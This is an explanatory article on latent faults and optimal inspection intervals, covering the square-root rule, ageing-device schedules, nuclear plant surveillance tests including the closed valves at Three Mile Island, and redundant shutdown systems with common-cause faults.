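# Latent errors, scrubbing and optimal inspection intervals

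## Hidden faults and the basic trade-off of periodic checking

A latent fault, or hidden fault, is one that exists in a device or in stored data but has had no visible effect, so it goes unnoticed until someone checks for it or needs the device or data. Such faults are typical of equipment that is mostly idle, such as safety valves, emergency generators and missiles in storage. They also occur in computer memory, on disks and in the notes that long-running AI agents keep for later use, where a wrong entry can go unread for a long time. The usual remedy is to check at intervals. Since the 1950s, researchers in operations research, the mathematics of planning and scheduling, have studied how long those intervals should be, and much of their work builds on one short calculation.

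Household smoke alarms are a familiar example of hidden faults, because a dead alarm looks much like a working one. Between 2019 and 2024, field teams working for the US Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) tested 1,314 smoke and carbon monoxide alarms in 985 homes. CPSC's *Survey on Use and Functionality of Smoke and Carbon Monoxide Alarms* (2024) reports that about 99% of US households have a smoke alarm, but an estimated 16% have no working alarm of either type, and nearly all of those households own alarms. Among households that believed all their alarms worked, 16% had at least one with a problem. Fire-safety bodies advise pressing the test button at least monthly, but 61% of households do it less often, according to Campus Safety's *Cut Your Risk of Dying in a Home Fire* (2024). FireRescue1 reports that a third told the surveyors they never do it.

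Computer scientists use the words "fault", "error" and "failure" more strictly than everyday English does. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) defines a failure as the event in which a system's service departs from correct service. An error is the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure, and a fault is the judged or supposed cause of an error. A worn memory cell is a fault, the flipped bit in it is an error, and the wrong total on a customer's bill is a failure. Many errors never cause a failure. A latent error is one that nobody has detected yet. Older writers on inspection use "failure" for the hidden event itself, which in this vocabulary is a latent fault.

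A demand is an event that requires the device to work, such as a fire or a power cut. Detection latency is the time from when a fault or error arises to when it is found. Test coverage, or recall, is the fraction of existing faults that a check detects. A test that sounded a smoke alarm's horn without exposing its sensor to smoke would have a coverage below one, because it would miss a sensor that cannot detect smoke. The basic calculation assumes a coverage of one.

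### The sawtooth

Suppose that a working device develops faults at a constant rate λ per hour, regardless of its age, and that it certainly works just after a check and any needed repair. Let R(s) be the probability that it still works s hours later. To work at time s + ds, it must work at time s and then survive the interval ds, so R(s + ds) = R(s)(1 − λ ds). The solution is R(s) = e^(−λs), so the probability that the device is faulty is 1 − e^(−λs). When λs is small, this is approximately λs, which grows linearly with the time since the check.

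At time T the next check comes, someone repairs whatever it reveals, and the chance of a fault drops back to zero. Plotted over many intervals, the chance of a fault climbs from 0 to about λT, falls, and climbs again, like the edge of a saw. An Argonne National Laboratory report by Vaurio and Sciaudone, *Unavailability Modeling and Analysis of Redundant Safety Systems* (1979), derives the average height of this curve, which engineers call the average unavailability:

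U = 1 − (1 − e^(−λT))/(λT) ≈ λT/2

The approximation can also be read as the fault rate, λ per hour, multiplied by the average time a fault stays hidden. That time is half an interval, because a fault is equally likely to begin at any point between two checks.

If λ = 0.00001 per hour, a fault occurs about once in eleven years. With yearly tests (T = 8,760 hours), the approximation gives U ≈ 0.044 and the exact formula gives 0.0425. With monthly tests (T = 730 hours), both give about 0.0037. The owner is therefore unprotected for about 16 days a year with yearly tests and about 32 hours a year with monthly tests, and doesn't know exactly when in either case.

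If demands fall at random with respect to the tests, U is also the chance that the device is dead when a demand comes. *Optimum Inspection Policies for a Standby Unit* (Nakagawa, 1980) considers a hospital's standby generator and a mains supply that fails six times a year on average. A generator with the fault rate above, tested yearly, would be dead in about one power cut in 23, or roughly once in four years. With monthly tests, this would happen once in 46 years. The paper also poses the scheduling problem without prices, as finding the longest interval that keeps the chance of a dead generator when the power fails below a fixed limit ε. Under the sawtooth approximation, this interval is T = 2ε/λ, which is 2,000 hours for a limit of 1%.

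### The square-root rule

If random faults are the only source of unavailability, the best test interval is zero, as Vaurio and Sciaudone note in the Argonne National Laboratory report. The best interval is above zero only if checking has drawbacks of its own.

Let each check cost c, and let each hour that the device spends faulty and unnoticed cost k. The cost of checking is then c/T per hour, and the expected cost of hidden faults is kλT/2 per hour, so the total is

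C(T) = c/T + kλT/2

Long intervals make the second term large and short intervals the first. Setting the derivative, −c/T² + kλ/2, to zero gives the best interval:

T* = √(2c/(kλ))

At this interval the two terms are equal, so half of the total cost, √(2ckλ), comes from checks and half from faults that the checks were too late to prevent. The interval is proportional to the square root of c/λ, so it only doubles when a check costs four times as much, and only halves when the fault rate quadruples. The textbook chapter *Inspection Policies* notes that the formula has the same form as a classical result about stock control, with the cost of placing an order in place of c and the cost of holding goods in place of k.

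For a device that does harm only if it has failed when an emergency occurs, Munford (1976), in *Inspection Policies for the Detection of System Failure*, shows how to derive k, the cost per hour of a hidden fault, from quantities that are easier to estimate. If an unmet emergency costs M, and emergencies occur at random once every A hours on average, then k is about M/A, provided that checks are much more frequent than emergencies.

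The trade-off can sometimes be measured in hours of lost protection instead of money. Suppose a test takes the device offline for 2 hours, and being offline is exactly as bad as being faulty. Then c = 2 and k = 1. With λ = 0.00001, T* = √400,000 ≈ 632 hours, or a test about every 26 days.

| Test interval | Share of time offline for tests | Share of time with a hidden fault | Total | Compared with the best |
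|---|---|---|---|---|
| 168 hours (a week) | 0.0119 | 0.0008 | 0.0127 | 2.0 times |
| 316 hours | 0.0063 | 0.0016 | 0.0079 | 1.25 times |
| 632 hours | 0.0032 | 0.0032 | 0.0063 | 1 |
| 730 hours (a month) | 0.0027 | 0.0037 | 0.0064 | 1.01 times |
| 1,265 hours | 0.0016 | 0.0063 | 0.0079 | 1.25 times |
| 8,760 hours (a year) | 0.0002 | 0.0438 | 0.0440 | 7.0 times |

Weekly testing, which sounds like the careful choice, leaves the owner unprotected for twice as much of the time as monthly testing does.

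Lecture notes on MIT OpenCourseWare give a fuller calculation that includes the time the device is out of service for repairs. Slower repairs make the device less available but have little effect on the best test interval T. A repair follows only when a test finds a fault, which happens in a fraction of about λT of tests, so the average repair time per hour is about λ times the length of a repair, regardless of T.

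The table also shows that the cost curve is fairly flat near its minimum. If the interval is r times the best one, the total cost is (r + 1/r)/2 times the minimum. Doubling or halving the interval therefore raises the total by 25%, and an interval 50% too long raises it by only 8%. This tolerance is useful because fault rates for reliable devices are hard to measure. An engineer who underestimates λ by a factor of four will choose an interval twice as long as the best one, which raises the total by the same 25%. Gross errors still raise the total substantially, as the last row shows.

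### Devices that age

Many devices do not have a constant fault rate. Seals harden and batteries run down, so an old unit that passed its last test is more likely to develop a fault soon than a new one. Richard Barlow, Larry Hunter and Frank Proschan dealt with the general case in 1963, and Munford sets out their result in detail. In their model, a device starts in working order and, at a random time, develops a fault that only a check can reveal. Each check is instantaneous, harmless and always right, and it costs c. Each hour that a fault stays hidden costs k. The task is to choose check times t₁, t₂, t₃ and so on that minimise the expected cost up to the moment of detection.

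Write F(t) for the probability that the fault has arisen by time t, and f(t) for its density, the probability per hour that it arises right at t. Barlow, Hunter and Proschan proved that a cheapest schedule exists whenever F is continuous and the mean life is finite, and that its check times must satisfy

tₙ₊₁ − tₙ = [F(tₙ) − F(tₙ₋₁)]/f(tₙ) − c/k

The equation comes from considering the effect of delaying the nth check slightly, by δ hours. A fault that arose since the previous check stays hidden for δ hours longer, at an expected cost of kδ[F(tₙ) − F(tₙ₋₁)]. But a fault that arises within those δ hours, which has probability f(tₙ)δ, is now found at the nth check instead of the next one. That saves k(tₙ₊₁ − tₙ) for the time between the two checks, plus the cost c of the extra check. In the best schedule, the expected cost of the delay equals the expected saving, which gives the equation.

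The equation generates every later check from t₁, so only t₁ has to be found. The three authors' procedure starts with the t₁ at which the expected loss from a hidden fault before the first check equals the cost of that check, and the schedule is computed from there. If the gaps between checks ever grow, t₁ is too long; if a gap is negative, t₁ is too short. t₁ is then adjusted and the schedule recomputed. The procedure requires f to be a "Pólya frequency function of order 2", a technical condition which implies that the fault rate never falls with age and that the best gaps never grow.

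If the fault rate is constant, the best gaps between checks are all equal, as Barlow and Hunter showed in 1960. A device that doesn't age is in the same condition after every clean check as it was at the start, so the best wait is the same each time. The exact interval T solves e^(λT) − 1 − λT = λc/k. Keeping only the first three terms of the exponential gives the square-root rule. In the worked case above, the exact interval is less than an hour shorter than 632 hours.

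*Inspection Policies* gives a numerical example of a device whose fault rate rises in proportion to its age. The mean life is about 443 units of time, and a check costs as much as leaving a fault undetected for ten units. The best schedule makes the first check at 206 units and then waits 102, 85 and 75 units between checks. By the fourteenth check the gap is down to 47 units. The square-root rule uses the mean life but ignores ageing, so it would set checks 94 units apart throughout, which is too often for a new device and not often enough for an old one.

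For one ageing device, checking at the best fixed interval costs only about 5% more than the optimal schedule, and a fixed interval is easier to remember. Kaio and Osaki (1988), in *Inspection policies*, compared the optimal schedule with three easier approximations for a device with a mean life of 200 units of time, where each check costs as much as a fault that stays hidden for 20 units. The optimal schedule cost 95.11. The approximations placed the first check up to 7% too early or 6% too late, and cost between 95.13 and 95.54. Kaio and Osaki concluded that the differences were not significant and that planners should use whichever method is handy. They did not include a fixed interval, but Munford's formula for evenly spaced checks gives a cost of about 99.65 for the same device at the best spacing, which is a check every 89 units. Munford warns that the gap can be considerable for other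 devices, and a fixed interval does worst where the fault rate changes most over the device's life.

### Keller's density of checks

The 1963 procedure was laborious before fast computers, and its repeated guessing made it hard to see what determined the answer. Keller (1974), in *Optimum Checking Schedules for Systems Subject to Random Failure*, simplified the problem by assuming that checks are frequent enough to be described by a smooth density n(t), the number of checks per unit of time at age t. The gap between checks near age t is then 1/n(t), and a fault that arises there stays hidden for about half that time on average.

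If h(t) is the fault rate at age t for a device that has survived so far, the expected cost per unit of time at that age is c·n(t) + k·h(t)/(2n(t)). This is the trade-off from before, with 1/n(t) in the place of T. Each age contributes separately to the total, so the planner can minimise at each age on its own, and the result is

n(t) = √(k·h(t)/(2c))

The gap at age t is therefore √(2c/(k·h(t))), which is the square-root rule with the device's current fault rate in place of a constant one. If the fault rate quadruples, the operator should check twice as often. To set the dates, the planner adds up n(t) from age zero and schedules a check each time the total reaches a whole number. Munford recommends this method over Keller's own, which sets each gap from the density at the last check and so never schedules a first check if a new device has a fault rate of zero.

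In the ageing example from the textbook chapter, Keller's formula puts the first four checks at 178, 282, 370 and 448, while the exact optimal times are 206, 308, 392 and 467. The gap narrows to 7 by the fourteenth check, which the formula puts at 1,033 and the exact optimum at 1,026. The formula is least accurate early in life, when checks are far apart and its assumption of frequent checking fits badly.

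All of these schedules depend on F, which may be unknown for a new kind of device. A cautious planner can then choose the minimax schedule, the one whose worst possible expected cost is lowest. Munford reports a solution that Cyrus Derman found in 1961 for a device whose life cannot exceed some known limit. With perfect checks, each gap in Derman's schedule is shorter than the one before by exactly c/k. This keeps the worst-case cost the same in every gap, because the owner has paid for more checks by the time a later fault begins, so that fault must be found sooner. Keller also gave a minimax solution for the smooth density, and *Inspection schedules* (2001) extends that approach to checks that take time or can miss faults. Minimax schedules guard against every possible F, including absurd ones, so a planner with even rough data on fault rates will usually do better by using the data.

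### Where real cases depart from the model

The square-root rule assumes that a check finds every fault. Kaio and Osaki find that when a check can miss faults and also raise false alarms, checks should not be evenly spaced, even for a device with a constant fault rate. The first wait should be longer than the later ones, which are all equal, because a new device is certain to work, while one that has just passed a fallible check may still be faulty. *Optimal Scheduling of Fallible Inspections* gives exact schedules for tests that are both fallible and slow, for any distribution of faults. Faults that lie wholly outside what a test examines are a separate problem, because repeating the test never finds them.

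The rule also doesn't account for the harm tests can do. A test can wear or break the device, and the person running it can leave a valve in the wrong position, so beyond some point extra tests cause more faults than they reveal.

A changing fault rate can alter the form of the rule as well as its numbers. Nakagawa's generator has a mean life of 2,000 hours, a test costs $3, and an unmet power cut costs $150. His first model assumes that each test leaves the generator as good as new, with its fault rate reset to zero. The chance of a fault then grows with the square of the time since the last test, and the same trade-off as before gives a cube-root rule, T = ∛(3c/(kb²)), where b is 0.001 per hour for this generator. The rule gives an interval of 444 hours, or 335 hours if an unmet power cut costs $350. Nakagawa's full calculation gives 439 and 330, while the square-root rule with the mean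 life would have given 342 and 224. Nakagawa adds that "as good as new" is not plausible in practice, since testing a machine does not reverse its ageing. When he lets the generator keep ageing through its tests, the best intervals become 594 and 318 hours. The assumption about what a test does to the machine therefore affects the schedule more than the cube-root approximation does.

The assumption of independence is harder to relax. The basic model has one device, but most safety systems have several that back each other up, so one hidden fault may do no harm until a second occurs. *Optimal Test Interval for a Monotone Safety System* (Aven, 2009) finds the best common test interval for such systems, assuming a complete overhaul whenever a test shows that one more step of deterioration would cause the system to fail. The cost follows the familiar curve, growing without limit as the interval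 shrinks to zero and levelling off at the full cost of downtime as the interval becomes very long. But Aven still assumes that the components deteriorate independently. Contaminated fuel can stop two generators in the same week, and one bad write can spoil a thousand records. In such cases, the backup is worth much less than calculated.

Finally, the loss may not be proportional to the time a fault stays hidden. An error that other work copies and builds on does more damage on its tenth day than on its first, so the intervals should be shorter than the rule gives. Munford considers a production line that drifts out of adjustment at an unknown time. The owner must then scrap everything made since the last good check, including items made before the fault. The loss covers the whole interval instead of half of it, much as when a long computation must return to its last verified state, and the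 best interval shrinks to √(c/(kλ)). In the worked case, this is 447 hours instead of 632.

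## Nuclear standby equipment and the harm done by tests

Much of the safety equipment at a nuclear power plant stands idle while the reactor runs. Emergency diesel generators start only if outside power fails, and emergency pumps run only if the normal cooling supply stops. Both must work on demand, because the fuel keeps giving off heat after the reactor shuts down. US plants therefore test this equipment on a schedule. The tests appear in each plant's Technical Specifications, the binding operating rules that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) issues. *Technical Specification Surveillance Requirement Frequency Improvements in Nuclear Power Plants* (Nguyen and Kitzmiller, 2016) gives intervals from a few hours to ten years.

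Engineers had long complained that these rules demanded too many tests, and that some of the tests made plants less safe. Kim, Martorell and colleagues (1992), in *Quantitative Evaluation of Surveillance Test Intervals Including Test-Caused Risks*, turned the complaint into a calculation for the NRC. They identify four ways in which a test can do harm:

- It can upset the running plant and cause a trip, which is a rapid shutdown of the reactor. At the Dresden 3 reactor in January 1985, a grease-clogged valve stuck open during a turbine test and set off a false overspeed signal, which led to a trip.
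- It can wear out the equipment.
- It can leave equipment in the wrong state, for instance if someone closes a valve for the test and forgets to reopen it.
- It can take the equipment out of service while the test lasts.

Tests also expose workers to radiation and take up their time. Kim and colleagues leave these effects out of the calculation because neither changes the chance of damage to the reactor core.

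### Test-detected and test-caused risk

Kim and colleagues measure everything in core-damage events per reactor-year. The figures come from a probabilistic risk assessment, which models the events that can upset a plant and the combinations of failures that could then damage the core.

Let R₁ be the core-damage frequency when a certain part is out of order, and R₀ the frequency when it works. If the part develops hidden faults at a rate λ and staff test it at intervals of T, it is faulty for a fraction λT/2 of the time on average, as in the sawtooth calculation. The test-detected risk is therefore

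R_D = (λT/2)(R₁ − R₀)

R_D is the risk to the plant from faults that arise between tests and remain until the next test detects them. R_C, the risk caused by testing, is the sum of the risks from trips, wear, equipment being in the wrong state, and downtime. Kim and colleagues call a test "risk-effective" if R_D is greater than R_C.

### The main steam isolation valve

In a boiling water reactor, steam flows from the reactor to the turbine through pipes that pass out of the containment, the sealed structure around the reactor. Main steam isolation valves close these pipes in an accident. They stand open in normal operation, so a valve that can no longer close looks the same as a working one. The usual quarterly test checks that each valve closes within a set time, typically three to five seconds. Such tests have revealed failed relays, failed limit switches and contaminated air supplies.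 But closing a valve on a running reactor can cause a trip.

To estimate the risk from these trips, Kim and colleagues reviewed the 1985 records of 30 boiling water reactors and found nine trips in which the plant lost its normal route for removing heat. A risk assessment of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania put the core-damage frequency from all events of this type at 5.42 × 10⁻⁷ per reactor-year. Valve tests had caused three of the nine trips, so the trip risk of quarterly testing is a third of that frequency, or 1.81 × 10⁻⁷. R_D for the same valves is 5.18 × 10⁻⁷.

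R_D grows in proportion to T. If every test has the same chance of causing a trip, the trip risk is proportional to the number of tests per year, and so to 1/T. Their sum has the same form as the total cost behind the square-root rule, so it is smallest where the two risks are equal. Scaled from the quarterly figures, they are equal when 5.18 × T/91 = 1.81 × 91/T, which gives

T = 91 × √(1.81/5.18) ≈ 54 days

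The crossing point and the minimum coincide only because one risk is proportional to T and the other to 1/T. If the valves aged so that R_D grew as T², the total risk would be smallest at about 79% of the interval at which the two risks are equal.

The table gives core-damage events per ten million reactor-years, scaled from the quarterly figures in the same way.

| Test interval | R_D | Trip risk | Total | Compared with the lowest |
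|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 0.8 | 11.8 | 12.6 | 2.1 times |
| 54 days | 3.1 | 3.1 | 6.1 | 1 |
| 91 days | 5.2 | 1.8 | 7.0 | 1.14 times |
| 150 days | 8.5 | 1.1 | 9.6 | 1.57 times |
| 182 days | 10.4 | 0.9 | 11.3 | 1.84 times |
| 365 days | 20.8 | 0.5 | 21.2 | 3.5 times |

Every interval longer than 54 days is risk-effective by Kim and colleagues' definition. A yearly test would qualify easily, since its R_D is 46 times its trip risk, but the total risk would be three and a half times the minimum. The criterion can therefore identify a plant that tests too often, such as Quad Cities Unit 2, where operators tested the valves every two weeks, but not one that tests too rarely.

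Kim and colleagues conclude that plants could extend the interval from 91 to 150 days, because the total "only marginally increases", from 6.99 × 10⁻⁷ to 9.64 × 10⁻⁷. This is a substantial relative increase of 38%, but the absolute increase is small, at one more core-damage event in about 3.8 million reactor-years. That is about 4% of the risk that the Peach Bottom assessment assigns to losses of outside power. In return, each plant would avoid about one trip per decade. The change may be worthwhile for the operator, but it makes the plant slightly less safe, because 91 days is already longer than the best interval.

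The figure of 54 days is uncertain because it depends on three trips. With two trips the best interval would have been 44 days, and with four it would have been 62. Kim and colleagues also calculate that one valve test in 15 causes a trip, but three trips at 30 plants with four tests each make one in 40. The difference arises because the assumed rate in the Peach Bottom assessment is 0.8 events of this type per year, while the 30 plants averaged 0.3. With one trip in 40 tests, the best interval falls to about 33 days, which weakens the case for 150 days. Wear and downtime, which this calculation leaves out, would lengthen the best interval.

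*Including Test Errors in Evaluating Surveillance Test Intervals*, a shorter paper on the same work by Kim, Martorell and colleagues, warns against extending an interval by more than about a factor of two, because staff who seldom perform a test will make more mistakes and so raise the chance of a trip per test. For this valve, that effect is small. At 182 days, trips account for only 8% of the total, so doubling the chance of a trip would add only 8%. The limit is still sensible, mainly because R_D keeps growing and a fault rate estimated under quarterly testing may not hold for a valve that stands still for much longer.

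### Wear in diesel generators

A trip either happens during a test or it doesn't, whereas wear accumulates from one test to the next. Kim and colleagues model this for emergency diesel generators, which can fail in two ways. A generator may fail because of the stress of starting and running, with a probability p₀ per demand, or it may develop a fault while idle, at a rate λ₀ per hour. Each test since the last overhaul makes both more likely. After n tests, the two quantities are

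p(n) = p₀(1 + w₁n) and λ(n) = λ₀(1 + w₂n)

where w₁ and w₂ are the fractions that one test adds. The full model has another term for ageing that would happen without any tests. Leaving that out, the average unavailability after n tests is p(n) + λ(n)T/2.

Kim and colleagues take p₀ = 0.02 and λ₀ = 0.00002 per hour from earlier studies of diesel reliability. They estimate w₁ at 0.0039 and w₂ at 0.0055, so 100 tests raise the chance of failure on demand by 39% and the standby fault rate by 55%.

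Testing remains risk-effective as long as the unavailability from hidden faults, λ₀T/2, exceeds the unavailability that past tests have added through wear, n(p₀w₁ + λ₀w₂T/2). With monthly tests, hidden faults contribute 0.0073 and each test adds about 0.00012, so the two contributions are equal after 61 tests, or about five years. With quarterly tests, the figures are 0.0219 and about 0.0002, so the contributions are equal after 111 tests, or about 28 years.

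Quarterly tests stay risk-effective for longer than monthly ones partly because they leave three times as much hidden-fault risk, so the risk from wear takes longer to exceed it. Their longer effectiveness is therefore not a strong argument for quarterly testing. Kim and colleagues point out that when the tests stop being risk-effective, the core-damage risk from hidden faults and wear together is 1.1 × 10⁻⁴ per year with quarterly tests and 3.5 × 10⁻⁵ with monthly ones.

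Five years after an overhaul, hidden faults and wear together make the generator unavailable for 1.4% of the time with monthly tests and 2.6% with quarterly tests. Unavailability stays lower with monthly tests for about 23 years after the overhaul. If the plant overhauls the generator every six years, average unavailability over the cycle is lowest with a test about every 19 days. In this model, wear alone gives no reason to test less often than once a month.

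The model probably overstates wear as well. Kim and colleagues had no data that separated wear from ordinary ageing, so they set w₁ and w₂ to make wear account for the whole rise in unavailability that an older model had attributed to ageing. If some of that rise would happen without testing, each test does less damage than they assume.

Wear matters more when tests are very frequent. The rules of the time usually required monthly diesel tests, but more frequent ones if a generator had failed too often in its last 100 tests. In the model, wear doubles a generator's unavailability in about two years if it is tested every three days, compared with 18 years if it is tested monthly. A rule that requires more tests after failures can therefore wear out the generators that are already the least reliable.

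### The closed valves at Three Mile Island

The best-known case of equipment in the wrong state comes from Three Mile Island Unit 2 in Pennsylvania, where part of the reactor core melted in 1979. Three Mile Island Alert's *The Nuclear Accident at Three Mile Island* reproduces the account by the President's Commission, the official inquiry. At 36 seconds after 4 a.m. on 28 March, a pump supplying water to the steam generators stopped. The other feedwater pumps also stopped, and the safety system shut down the turbine.

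The emergency feedwater pumps then started automatically, but a closed valve on each of the two emergency lines kept the water from reaching the steam generators. Staff had closed both valves two days earlier for a routine test of the pumps. Indicator lights in the control room showed that the valves were closed, but a maintenance tag covered one light and nobody noticed the other. About eight minutes passed before an operator discovered the problem and opened the valves.

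The commission could not establish why the valves were closed. Perhaps nobody reopened them after the test, or someone reopened them and later closed them again by mistake. The commission concluded that the eight minutes without emergency feedwater added to the operators' confusion but had no significant effect on the outcome. The serious damage followed from a different valve, which stuck open and let cooling water escape from the reactor. Although the closed valves did not cause the accident, they are a warning that a test could leave standby equipment disabled.

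Kim and colleagues describe the same kind of error in general terms. If a test requires shutting two valves, an operator who forgets to reopen them disables both the main line and its backup. A similar lapse contributed to the 2005 explosion at the Buncefield fuel depot in England, where a safety switch had been left inoperable.

Testing less often does little to prevent this harm. Suppose each test has a probability ε of leaving a valve shut, and only the next test would reveal it. Longer intervals make such errors rarer, but each lasts proportionally longer, so the valve is wrongly shut for a fraction ε of the time whatever the interval. *Risk-Informed Optimization of Surveillance Test Intervals* (Sirén and Jänkälä, 2016) likewise assumes that the interval has no effect on such errors for valves that staff operate during the test.

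A separate check of valve positions soon after the test is much more effective. If ε is one in 1,000 and a colleague checks the valves eight hours after each monthly test, the fraction of time lost falls from 0.001 to about 0.00001. This assumes the colleague always finds the error.

### How US plants set their intervals

US plants can now change many of their own test intervals without asking the NRC each time. They use a method from the Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade association, set out in *Risk-Informed Technical Specifications Initiative 5b* (2007). According to a notice in the Federal Register (2009), the NRC approved it in September 2007, and the accompanying model change to the rules covers reactors from all four US vendors. The tests stay in the binding rules, but their frequencies move to a programme that the plant controls. An NRC document records this change for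 Three Mile Island Unit 1, the undamaged reactor at the site, after an application that its owner supplemented in 2010.

A plant normally lengthens a test interval one step at a time, for example from monthly to quarterly or from quarterly to half-yearly. Before the plant extends the same interval again, the equipment must pass three tests in a row, or two if the interval is longer than six months. For each change, analysts use the plant's risk assessment to calculate the added core-damage frequency, which must stay below 10⁻⁶ per year. All the changes together must add less than 10⁻⁵ per year. The corresponding limits for the frequency of large early releases of radioactive material are ten times lower.

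If analysts can't tell which failures arise during idle time and which come from the stress of starting, they must treat all of them as idle-time failures. This gives the highest estimate of how much a longer interval would increase the risk of failure. They must also repeat the calculation with the fault rate tripled. A panel of plant experts then considers factors that the calculation may leave out, such as whether the test keeps bearings lubricated or electrical contacts clean. After the change, the plant monitors the equipment and shortens the interval again if necessary.

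Testing the steam valve every 150 days instead of every 91 adds about 2.7 × 10⁻⁷ core-damage events per year, well below the limit of 10⁻⁶. If the fault rate is tripled, the increase is 9.4 × 10⁻⁷, just under the limit. The valves also seal the containment, so a plant would have to check the limits on radioactive releases separately.

Nguyen and Kitzmiller, who work for the reactor maker Westinghouse, describe a change that went ahead although one estimate of its risk exceeded the limit. Reactor trip breakers cut the power that holds the control rods up, so that the rods drop into the core and shut the reactor down. Extending the breakers' test interval from two months to six tripled their estimated chance of failure and cut the time lost to testing by two thirds. The net increase in core-damage frequency was 4 × 10⁻⁷ per year. With the failure probabilities tripled again, it was 1.8 × 10⁻⁶,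 above the limit. The analysts still judged the change acceptable, citing safety margins, operating experience and the breakers' environment. The NEI method allows this when the main estimate is within the limit, though a result above the limit with the tripled probabilities prompts a closer look.

Plant operators use the NEI method to judge whether a longer test interval adds little enough risk to be acceptable. They may want a longer interval for reasons such as lower labour costs, shorter outages or less radiation exposure for workers. The method doesn't identify the interval with the lowest risk, so operators could follow it correctly and choose an interval much longer than the safest one.

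### What the Loviisa plant found

Sirén and Jänkälä reviewed 57 test intervals together at the Loviisa plant in Finland, which their employer, Fortum, operates. They wanted to reduce the frequency of tests that did little for safety and find any that should be done more often. They limited any resulting increase in the estimated frequencies of core damage and of large releases to 1% each.

They began by asking how many faults the tests actually find. In the plant's own records, 32% of failures in safety-related equipment had come to light in other ways, such as through alarms, during normal operation or by chance. The share was 12% for standby pumps, 31% for diesel generators and 94% for measuring instruments. This matters because a longer interval delays only the discoveries that depend on the test. If a fraction r of failures comes to light in other ways, changing the interval from T₁ to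 T₂ multiplies the unavailability by

r + (1 − r)T₂/T₁

Tripling the interval for a diesel generator therefore multiplies its unavailability by about 2.4 instead of 3. For an instrument, the factor is only 1.12.

Sirén and Jänkälä concluded that the plant could extend 27 of the 57 intervals, 19 of them from 4 weeks to 12. Together, the 27 extensions would raise the core-damage frequency by 0.91% and the frequency of large releases by 0.45%. One extension would lower both frequencies, because the test requires staff to stop and restart the cooling of the spent-fuel pool.

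For most of the tests, the estimated risk rises with the interval, so the calculation gives no best interval. An exception is a group of three safety systems that staff test every four weeks. During the test they open some valves and close others, and if one valve fails to return to its position in an emergency, a system could lose half its capacity. Testing every two weeks would raise the overall risk, because the extra downtime would outweigh the benefit of finding faults sooner. Extending the interval to 8 or 12 weeks would raise the risk by less than the margin of error.

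Two other tests looked worth doing more often. Testing an additional emergency feedwater pump every two weeks instead of every four would cut the core-damage frequency by 0.26%, but Sirén and Jänkälä judged that this did not justify the extra wear, for which they had no estimate. Testing an additional diesel generator every four weeks instead of every six would cut the frequency by 0.34%. That generator was fairly new and had failed often, and they expected most of the benefit to disappear as its early defects were fixed.

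When the review came out in 2016, the plant had adopted only some of the changes that had a negligible effect on risk. A long-delayed replacement of its automation systems was still under way, and Sirén and Jänkälä did not want intervals that changed with every update of the risk model. They planned to do a fuller optimisation later.

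## Redundant shutdown systems and incomplete proof tests

Chemical plants, refineries and fuel depots have automatic shutdown systems, called safety instrumented systems, that may stand idle for years before an emergency. Each has a sensor that measures something such as pressure or liquid level, a logic unit that compares the reading with a limit, and a final element, usually a valve, that stops the flow. All three must work for a shutdown to succeed. Staff run periodic checks, called proof tests, to look for hidden faults.

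The international standard IEC 61508 and its counterpart for the process industries, IEC 61511, grade these systems into safety integrity levels (SILs) by their average unavailability. A system that is unavailable 1% to 10% of the time meets SIL 1, and each further level is ten times stricter, up to SIL 4 at 0.001% to 0.01%. These bands apply to systems that face a demand no more than about once a year.

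Since average unavailability is about λT/2, a system's safety integrity level (SIL) depends on how often staff test it. Green and Bell (2017), in *Proof Testing… A key performance indicator for designers and end users*, give the example of a system that develops hidden faults at a rate of 1.6 × 10⁻⁶ per hour. Its unavailability is 0.007 with yearly tests, which meets SIL 2, but 0.014 with tests every two years, which meets only SIL 1. The boundary is at about 17 months, so extending the interval from one year to 18 months lowers the system to SIL 1 even if the equipment stays the same.

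When the unavailabilities of the sensor, the logic unit and the valve are small, their sum is approximately the unavailability of the whole system. A valve that is unavailable 3% of the time therefore limits the system to SIL 1, however good the other parts are. Designers often respond by installing two devices instead of one.

### Two devices tested together

Suppose that either of two identical valves can stop the flow, and that staff test both on the same day. At time t after the test, each valve is faulty with a probability of about λt. If the faults are independent, both valves are faulty with probability (λt)². The average over the interval is

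U = (1/T) ∫₀ᵀ (λt)² dt = (λT)²/3

Squaring the average for one valve gives (λT)²/4, which is too low because each valve is most likely to be faulty just before the next test, when the other is too.

With λ = 0.00001 per hour and yearly tests, one valve is unavailable 4.4% of the time and the pair only 0.26%. Halving the test interval halves the single valve's unavailability but cuts the pair's to a quarter. On this calculation, frequent testing of redundant devices looks well worth the effort.

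### Common-cause faults

Some faults strike both devices at once. Dirt in a shared air supply can jam two valves, and a technician can set two sensors to the same wrong limit. Let β be the share of faults that affect both. They arise at a rate βλ, and each one stays hidden for half an interval on average, so the pair behaves partly like a single device with a lower fault rate. NTNU's *Shock model*, from the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, gives a formula that for two devices becomes

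U ≈ (λT)²/3 + βλT/2

A stricter version multiplies λ by (1 − β) in the squared term, since only that fraction of faults is independent. This makes little difference when β is small. The table uses λ = 0.00001 per hour and β = 0.05.

| Test interval | One device | Two devices: independent faults | Two devices: common-cause faults | Two devices: total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A year | 0.0438 | 0.00256 | 0.00219 | 0.00475 |
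| Half a year | 0.0219 | 0.00064 | 0.00110 | 0.00173 |
| A quarter | 0.0110 | 0.00016 | 0.00055 | 0.00071 |
| A month | 0.0037 | 0.00002 | 0.00018 | 0.00020 |

Going from yearly to monthly tests cuts the squared term by a factor of 144, but the total falls only by a factor of 24. With monthly tests, common-cause faults make up 91% of the total, so doubling the test frequency would do little more than halve it. The two terms are equal when λT = 3β/2, which here means a test about every ten months, and at any shorter interval common-cause faults contribute more than half of the total.

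They also limit how much a second device helps. However often staff test, the pair's unavailability can't fall below β times that of one device, so with β = 0.05 the second device can reduce unavailability by a factor of 20 at most. Near that limit, engineers gain more by making the devices less alike or separating whatever they share.

Common-cause faults change the best interval too. If a round of tests costs c and each hour without protection costs k, the cost per hour is

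c/T + k[(λT)²/3 + βλT/2]

If all faults are independent, the best interval is T = ∛(3c/(2kλ²)). Where common-cause faults dominate, the square-root rule applies with βλ in place of λ, so T = √(2c/(kβλ)). If a round of tests costs as much as two hours without protection, a planner who ignores common-cause faults would test the devices in the table about every 3,110 hours, while the full formula gives a best interval of about 2,240 hours.

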